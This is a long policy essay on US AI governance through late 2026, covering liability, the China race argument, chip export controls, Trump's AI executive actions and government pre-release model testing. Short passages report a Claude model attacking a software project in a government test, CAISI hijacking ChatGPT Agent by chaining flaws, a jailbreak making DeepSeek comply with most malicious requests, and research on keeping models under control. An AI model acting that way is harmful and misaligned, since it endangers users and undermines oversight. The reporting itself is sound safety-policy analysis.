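Anthropic makes a convenient example, because Kahn reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion. Suppose some precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that Anthropic's model causes such a pandemic. The expected benefits are

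- to society: $13 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $13 billion;
- to Anthropic's owners: at most $965 billion ÷ 1,000 = $965 million.

If the precaution costs $5 billion, it is well worth taking, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. This also assumes that the victims' families could prove which model the attacker had used and that it made a difference. The incentive is even weaker for a small company, which can lose only its few million dollars and may be just as careless. Lawsuits would also be impossible if AI killed everyone.

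Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but insurers can cover only so much too. The United States has faced this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry insurance and has capped their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion per accident. A shared industry fund now supplements the insurance, and the government still licenses every reactor.

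Lawsuits also do little about near misses. Claude attacked a real software project during the British government's test in July 2026. The AI Security Institute reported no harm, so a court probably would have had nothing to compensate. A safety regulator could have investigated anyway, as aviation regulators do after two planes nearly collide.

Liability and advance rules can work together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which the government would test every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the testers missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway, which largely removes the danger of a DMV-style queue. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, and the test results would make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know about a danger. The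 institute warns that the testing would be of little use unless the agency had enough staff to test every release.

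## Competition with China and the sale of AI chips

Sacks's warning that "a DMV for AI" would let China move ahead is probably the tech right's most useful argument in Washington, because it appeals to people who have no interest in startups or effective accelerationism. At a July 2025 event described in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025), Sacks said that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable". Vance told the same audience that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders".

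The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. America's lead over China is short.
3. Safety rules slow American developers, and China will not slow its own developers to match.
4. Therefore, safety rules help China.

In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The most thorough critique of dropping safety oversight to win the race is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping oversight would make the winner more secure. He thinks it would only if leads last, oversight slows companies substantially, and the benefits of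 arriving first exceed the dangers of arriving without safeguards.

### Whether a lead would last

Abiri's evidence on America's lead over China comes mostly from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China at the time, and nearly twelve times as much private AI investment.

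The MMLU figure exaggerates the change, because scores cannot differ much once the best models approach full marks. The general point is still sound, and it is in tension with the race argument, since a lead that China could erase in six months does not look like a decisive advantage.

A few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself, because the leader would then get further ahead, but Sacks can't easily make this argument because he said in August 2025 that no such takeoff was happening. His stronger argument is that if most of the world builds its products on American chips and models, switching will be expensive, and a temporary technical lead will become a lasting commercial one. That is plausible, though a few weeks of safety testing would probably not lose American companies many customers.

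### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. Abiri puts R1's training cost at $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, but notes that its total development cost was probably much higher. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

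R1 convinced many people that China was months rather than years behind. Republicans had promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's order, so R1 did not cause Trump's decision to do so, but it gave Sacks a new argument for it. He wrote on 27 January that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China would "obviously not".

This was a weak inference, because Biden's order had required at most a few hundred hours of paperwork a year from each developer, which cannot explain why a Chinese company caught up. Sacks was also wrong to suggest that China left its companies alone. Since August 2023, Beijing has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, and Abiri reports that regulators delayed the search company Baidu's chatbot for about six months.

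R1 also started an argument about chips. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to meet American export limits, and Abiri takes this as evidence that clever engineering can overcome a shortage of hardware. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so R1 partly shows what a good laboratory could do with chips that the early controls allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

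### How much rules slow companies down

Abiri argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator, for example, let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorise them by 40 per cent. In America, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process.

These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that a review is faster than no review, and 9.9 months is longer than the lead Sacks claims for America. Baidu's six-month wait is also a problem for Abiri's argument, since it suggests that approval rules can slow a company. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and says the Dodd-Frank Act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

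Much depends on what a rule slows. Suppose America is six months ahead and China's pace does not change.

- If a rule delays every public release by a month, America's lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because companies can keep doing research while they wait.
- If a rule makes research itself 5 per cent slower, America loses 0.6 months of progress a year, so its lead lasts 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 years.
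- If a rule halves the speed of research, the lead is gone in a year.

The race argument is therefore much stronger against rules that slow research than against rules that hold up a release for a few weeks.

### Whether speed makes America safer

Abiri's last objection is that racing to build AI unsafely endangers the country that wins. If American companies build a model that can help design a pathogen, and rivals have a similar one within months, America will have gained only a brief advantage while creating a lasting threat to itself.

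The tech right's best reply is that China may build such models anyway, so it is better for Americans to have them first and prepare. Events in 2026 offer some support for this. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. It also predicts that foreign governments would soon be using similar technology, if they were not already.

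But Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 50 companies at that point, and the White House opposed its plan to expand access to 120. Any head start the model gave America depended partly on Anthropic not having released it to everyone. A lead is also worth little if a foreign spy can copy the model's weights, so a rule requiring companies to guard them would help America compete. Someone who fully agrees with Sacks about the danger of losing to China could still want such rules.

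### The diffusion rule and the Gulf deals

Export controls are the part of AI policy where Washington has tried to slow China directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended the system to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups:

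- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none.
- Most other countries had a basic allowance of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with ways to earn more.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. It exempted open-weight models.

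The technology industry strongly opposed the rule, as did several friendly governments placed in the middle group. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. For the next eighteen months, companies had to work out which parts of the rule still mattered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, only in November 2026.

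Sacks objected that a country unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. He has described winning the race largely in terms of market share, with most of the world's AI running on American technology. The Gulf was the first big test of this idea. Trump visited the region the week BIS abandoned the rule, and Sacks helped negotiate a plan for an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. American officials discussed letting the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, so a single year's imports could have been ten times the rule's basic allowance for three years. The first large approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared up to 35,000 top-end Nvidia chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

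The chip sales to the Gulf states fit the race argument fairly well. These states have money and energy to spare, and data centres there can serve American companies. The main worry was that the chips, or access to them, would leak to China.

### Selling chips to China

Selling AI chips to China itself is much harder to reconcile with a race against China. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

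In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200. The H200 has six to seven times the H20's processing performance, by the measure used in American export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement, which began in January 2026. Officials reviewed each application, and the chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

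Sacks was a vocal supporter of looser chip controls, according to Platformer. One argument for them is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips stay dependent on America, because programmers who have spent years writing for Nvidia's CUDA software find it hard to switch to another company's chips. Another is that Nvidia's sales in China take business from Huawei, leaving it with less money to improve its own chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar case to a podcaster in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

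One objection to the sales is that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else. If a month of American delay matters enough to rule out safety testing, then selling hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to America's main rival should matter too. Supporters can answer that the H200 is a generation old and that America keeps the best chips for itself, but older chips can still train models, and a buyer can partly make up for lower quality by buying more.

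The theory also depends on the Chinese government letting its companies become dependent, which it mostly refused to do. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then Chinese chips had taken over much of the market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

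An H200 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of their maximum would take about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would take about five days, if anyone could link them all.

Beijing's refusal arguably supports half of Sacks's theory, because China would have no reason to keep Nvidia out if Nvidia's sales did not threaten Chinese chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing wants to build demand for its own chips. But Beijing's control over imports also lets it admit enough Nvidia chips for its best laboratories and save the rest of the market for Huawei, which gives China the computing power without much of the dependence on American chips.

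### Security conservatives against the tech right

Many Republicans regard China as the main threat to the United States and want to deny it advanced technology. They were natural allies of the tech right on Biden's safety rules, since both groups wanted America to win the competition with China, but they disagreed about chip sales. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, backed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. On chip sales, these Republicans are closer to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has long argued for tighter controls, than to Sacks.

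The dispute became a crisis in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a meeting on 5 November, citing six high-level sources. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, secretary of state Marco Rubio, defence secretary Pete Hegseth and trade representative Jamieson Greer all wanted to restrict companies suspected of smuggling. Lutnick warned that this would start a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions, and then approved them for the third time that year. Six days later the Commerce Department still had not acted. Its spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

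So the split does not exactly match membership in the tech right. Musk belongs to the coalition but wanted the controls, while Lutnick, who resisted them, came from Wall Street. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick had been trying to protect relations with China.

*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by *The Information*, cited three sources in reporting that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Scissors and Wong (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

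### Chip exports in December 2026

The hawks won the next dispute on 16 November, when the government issued a rule against renting chips to China through data centres in other countries. The older controls on physical shipments had not covered this practice. BIS (2026) made the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

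Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The administration abandoned Biden's worldwide system but has rebuilt a smaller version of it for places where it thinks Chinese companies get access to restricted chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which America has never allowed China to buy. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

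Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China the same week. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The government's policy is still to consider H200 licences case by case.

Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to undo. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported an effort to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. In late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment". Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to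 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump lifted the H20 ban on his own but could not lift this one that way. He could probably still license the older H200.

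## What the 2025 executive actions repealed, replaced and kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Because this took only one line, it gave his officials much less trouble than chip sales, which they argued about for nearly two years. His administration then spent six months deciding how to replace the order, and the result contains much more about AI safety than the revocation would suggest.

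### The revocation of 20 January

Trump repealed Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The AI order is 59th in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons for the repeals concern diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and inflation. He doesn't mention AI in those reasons or make any of the tech right's arguments about startups, China or existential risk.

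The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to his agencies, so the Commerce Department immediately lost its basis for demanding information from AI developers. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 3, which Musk's xAI released that February, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If that is right, the reporting duty ended a few weeks before the release of one of the first models it clearly covered.

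Revoking an order does not undo the work agencies have already finished under it. Biden's order was 448 days old when Trump revoked it, and most of its deadlines had been a year or less, so agencies had already published many of the reports and guidelines it required. Trump therefore told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents, and told his national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda separately.

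The national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015 also remained in effect, as the White House confirmed in a letter to Congress on 17 March 2025. Biden had relied on it for his plan for reports from cloud companies. Trump or a later president could use it to revive that plan without declaring a new emergency.

### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People often credit this order with repealing Biden's, and Trump has done so himself. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that he had acted under it to revoke "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". But the January text already refers to Biden's order as revoked.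 What Trump did in it was

- make it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance";
- order a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order;
- give his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan;
- give the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. There was little binding regulation to review, because the Commerce Department's reporting rule was still a proposal.

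On 20 January Trump assigned the review to general policy staff, but the 23 January order gave the AI part of it to his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, his "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". This gave Sacks a formal role in deciding what to keep, which his post as czar did not give him by itself.

In his January 2025 order, Trump mentioned safety only when citing the title of Biden's order. The only quality he asked of AI systems was that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

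### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first meeting in this series, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but said little about which ones should stay.

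Vance spent much of the speech making the tech right's case against regulation. He warned that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company, which is Andreessen's argument about Baptists and bootleggers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later quoted another passage from the speech, in which Vance said that onerous rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

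The United States then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed. The statement called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe. It was not binding, so the refusal did not change American law.

The US refusal to sign the summit statement is also weaker evidence of hostility to safety than it looks. Britain declined to sign too, partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity for similar reasons. A government very concerned about catastrophic risk could also have refused to sign. Vance's speech is much better evidence of the administration's views.

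### The budget office's April memos

The budget office issued its two new memos on 3 April, about ten days late. One governs how federal agencies use AI and the other how they buy it.

Biden's order, as published by the White House, called for minimum safeguards wherever an agency's use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. These were to include checking data quality, reducing discrimination, telling people that AI was involved, monitoring the system and letting people appeal to a human. His budget office turned these into detailed rules in March 2024.

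Trump's budget office kept most of the structure. Each large agency still has a chief AI officer. Agencies must still test a system before using it for an important decision, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. The new memo replaces Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single one, "high-impact". It drops the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, although agencies still have to consider civil rights when they assess a system's effects.

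A veterans' hospital that wanted AI to help decide which patients to treat first would have to test the system under either president's rules. Only Biden's rules would also have specifically required it to check whether the system put black patients lower on the list for no medical reason, and to fix it if so. The April memos seem mostly to revise Biden's rules, though the administration describes them as a removal of "onerous rules".

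### The AI Action Plan of 23 July

In February the White House science office had asked the public what the action plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 responses. Andrews notes in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that they came from universities and civil society as well as industry. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic asked the government to improve its testing of powerful models for national-security dangers. The finished plan included something each company wanted, so it is hard to tell whose comments influenced it.

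Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on 23 July, one day after the 180-day deadline. Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. The 28-page plan contains more than 90 actions, according to the White House (2025).

The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies. The law firm behind McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes its goals as nonbinding, and it places no duty on any AI company. The three executive orders that Trump signed the same day do bind agencies. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises them:

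- one requires agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral;
- one speeds up the construction of data centres;
- one sets up a programme to sell American AI abroad, from chips to finished applications.

Trump announced the orders at an event that the *All-In* podcast co-hosted, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. A presidential adviser who hosted the podcast had helped write the plan that it helped launch.

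The data-centre order revoked a second order, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025 to get AI infrastructure built on federal land. Counsel Stack dates the revocation to 23 July, six months after Trump revoked the 2023 order. Trump probably felt less urgency about this one because he wanted data centres too. He mainly objected to conditions such as clean power.

### What became of each part of Biden's order

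| Part of Biden's 2023 order | Fate | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training runs and model weights | Ended | Lapsed on 20 January 2025, with the permanent rule still only a proposal |
| Developers' reports on safety tests | Ended | Lapsed the same day; companies may still agree to government testing |
| Reports on very large computing clusters | Ended | Lapsed the same day |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Ended | Instruction lapsed before any final rule; the emergency power remains |
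| Technical guidance on AI risk | Mostly completed | NIST published its main guidance on generative AI in July 2024; the Action Plan calls for cuts to the underlying framework |
| Study of open-weight models | Completed | Published in July 2024; the Action Plan also favours open models |
| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | Completed, then ended | Guidelines came out in April 2024; the plan to make parts of them mandatory lapsed |
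| Biosecurity screening of DNA orders | Rewritten | Trump ordered a new version in May 2025; the Action Plan asks for stronger enforcement |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten | New memos in April 2025 kept most safeguards |
| Civil-rights guidance | Partly completed, then ended | Some guidance came out in 2024; the instructions behind it lapsed |
| National security memorandum on AI | Completed, later replaced | In force from October 2024 to June 2026 |
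| Shared computing for researchers | Kept | The Action Plan continues the pilot programme |

The order's demands on private companies, listed in the first four rows, all ended. Most of the other rows cover the government's own work, much of which survived in some form. Biden's officials had finished a lot of that work before Trump took office, which limited the effect of revoking the order.

Of the government's own tasks, civil-rights guidance fared worst. Biden had told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire people, and the housing department to give similar advice on tenant-screening software. Both published guidance in the spring of 2024. Trump then revoked earlier orders that supported this work. His list of 78 revocations included a racial-equity order on which Biden had based parts of the AI order. The next day he revoked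 a 1965 order that barred federal contractors from discriminating and made the Labor Department responsible for checking that they complied.

Congress's anti-discrimination laws still apply, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program can still sue. But they will get less help from the government in showing what the employer should have done.

Biden's national security memorandum lasted much longer than the order that produced it. It set rules for military and intelligence agencies, and Trump's national security adviser had until 6 March 2025 to recommend whether to keep it. Trump did not replace it until 5 June 2026, when he issued his own memorandum on speeding up the use of AI in national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The administration complained of Biden's "ideological mandates". The privacy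 group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Biden's version stressed human rights and privacy, while Trump's "pays lip service" to rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them.

### What the plan kept or added on safety

The plan's most surprising passage is about how little anyone understands frontier models. Its authors wrote that the people who build language models "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes the models hard to predict and risky to use where lives are at stake. They proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for ambitious technology, on three subjects that safety researchers care about:

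- interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model;
- control, which means keeping a model within limits even if it tries to get round them;
- robustness, which means making a model hard to trick or sabotage.

Sacks signed the plan three months before he attacked an essay in which Jack Clark made the same point about how little AI's makers understand it. Clark's conclusions were much gloomier than the plan's.

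The plan also has two sections on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how reliably it does it. According to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), agencies would get guidelines for running their own tests, and regulators would "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would work with developers to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Biden's order named largely the same dangers, but it required companies to hand over their test results, whereas the plan relies on their cooperation.

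The plan is arguably stricter on biosecurity than Biden was. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and so could someone trying to build a dangerous virus. A careful supplier checks each order for dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Biden told agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework, but suppliers only had to attest that they followed it. The plan calls for "enforcement mechanisms" instead of "voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would help if a customer turned away by one company tried another.

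Both versions apply only to institutions that take federal research money, so a private buyer could still look for a supplier that does not screen. Trump ordered a revised framework in May 2025, but his science office missed the 90-day deadline.

The plan's section on incident response covers failures of AI systems and attacks on them. The government's cybersecurity agency would add AI to the instructions federal agencies follow in a cyber emergency, and a new centre would share warnings about AI security threats with operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. The plan also calls for better protection of AI companies against spies and dishonest employees, and for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Trump's advisers offered to help companies guard their model weights, but dropped Biden's request for information on how companies were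 guarding them.

The danger of AI escaping human control is much less prominent in the plan than in Biden's policy. Biden's definition of a risky model included the ability to evade human control, and developers had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. The plan's list of national-security risks in frontier models includes neither ability. The research on control deals with part of the problem, and the introduction includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", but the existential-risk framing, already a small part of Biden's policy, is an even smaller part of the plan.

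### Repudiation or continuity

Some readers regard all this as a rejection of AI safety, and the administration has given them plenty of evidence. The plan's introduction refers to Biden's "dangerous actions" on AI. A later passage says more carefully that his order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which suggests that the order was not itself such a regime. More than 90 labour, consumer and civil-rights groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that July, arguing that Trump's plan served big companies. They had good reason to object, since the plan tells officials to remove "misinformation" and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from NIST's guide to managing AI risks, and to reconsider past Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI companies.

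Others saw much the same safety policy in new wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* judged many of the plan's provisions part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, though it raised concerns about those on state laws and "objective" models. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Bullock (2025) listed frontier model testing first among the parts that excited him. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) noted that the plan, including its support for evaluations, matches many of the 89 recommendations in a bipartisan congressional report from December 2024.

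Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, so its approval carries more weight than a company's would. But a group that wants the administration to carry out the best parts of a plan also has a reason to praise them loudly. Bullock also warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

In May 2025, two months before the plan came out, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. The plan relies on the foundation for its interpretability research, testing sites and shared computing. Congress mostly refused the cut, so the agency can still do this work, but the request is hard to reconcile with making such research a high priority.

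Whether the 2025 actions repudiated safety depends on the kind of safety. The critics are right about fairness, because the administration removed most of what Biden had ordered. The case for continuity is good on weapons, cyberattacks and technical research. Biden's tools for overseeing frontier models were weak, but his order gave the government a right to know that a company was training such a model and what its tests had found. The most important change for frontier models was the loss of that right, which left the government having to ask companies for the information after 20 January 2025.

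### The order on "woke AI"

In one area, the administration required more of AI models than Biden had. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), one of the three July orders, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be neutral, meaning their developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

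Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These were real failures, and a buyer can reasonably want a model without them. Trump went further and wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", the only existential threat he mentions in the order.

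Agencies enforce the requirements through their contracts with vendors. A vendor whose model breaks the rules gets a reasonable time to fix it. If it fails and the agency cancels the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. Vendors can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) notes that vendors need not hand over model weights. The budget office issued detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after its deadline of 20 November. The guidance relies heavily on documents that vendors disclose, so the order is milder in practice than its title suggests.

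Defenders have a fair argument that this is purchasing policy rather than regulation. Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" the behavior of AI models sold privately, and Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Executive Order and Presidential Actions Hub* concludes that private-sector AI is unaffected. Biden used federal purchasing in a similar way, asking his budget office to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" in the AI that agencies used.

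The legal point is correct, but developers usually sell the government much the same model they sell everyone else. A company could make a separate federal version, or it could avoid that work by changing the main one. Anyone who thinks a few hundred hours of paperwork under Biden threatened innovation has reason to be at least a little concerned about the effect on the main model.

Neutrality is also much harder to check than a count of training operations. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an answer that looked biased among the millions its model produces each day. Trump's examples of dogma included several ideas from the left and none from the right. Two weeks before he signed the order, xAI's Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. His examples left this out, though it was a worse failure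 than the Vikings. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation called the order's implications for black communities "deeply concerning".

This should have worried Sacks, who fears a state that works with a dominant AI company to censor people. He could reply that the order stops developers from slanting their models, which is the opposite of censorship. But that reply depends on officials judging slant fairly, which the tech right does not usually trust them to do.

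The administration set another condition for military AI in June 2026. Companies must get prior approval to disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a system would therefore need the government's permission to change it.

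## Government testing of models before release

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had voluntary agreements to test frontier models before release, and these survived the revocation of Biden's order. In the spring of 2026, one Anthropic model led officials who had dismissed AI safety to want much more of this testing. They have brought some of it back, and it is officially voluntary but has sometimes been compulsory in practice.

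### From AISI to CAISI

AISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. AISI tested them with its British counterpart and published the results. In December 2024, for example, the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of public cybersecurity exercises, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

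AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and none of its staff went with Vance to the Paris summit. In March, Wired reported that NIST, AISI's parent agency, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in the institute's research partners. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Platformer, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

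CAISI's new instructions changed less than Lutnick's announcement suggested. He told it to be the industry's main contact in government, sign voluntary testing agreements, and check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. AISI had already been doing most of that. He also told CAISI to look for hidden dangers in foreign models and to argue against foreign rules that burdened American companies.

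Testing continued, and in September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with another trick and took control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work, because the government found something the company had missed and the company had a strong incentive to fix it.

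Later that month CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, and the evaluation was also the sort of safety test that AISI would have run.

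### Why Claude Mythos alarmed officials

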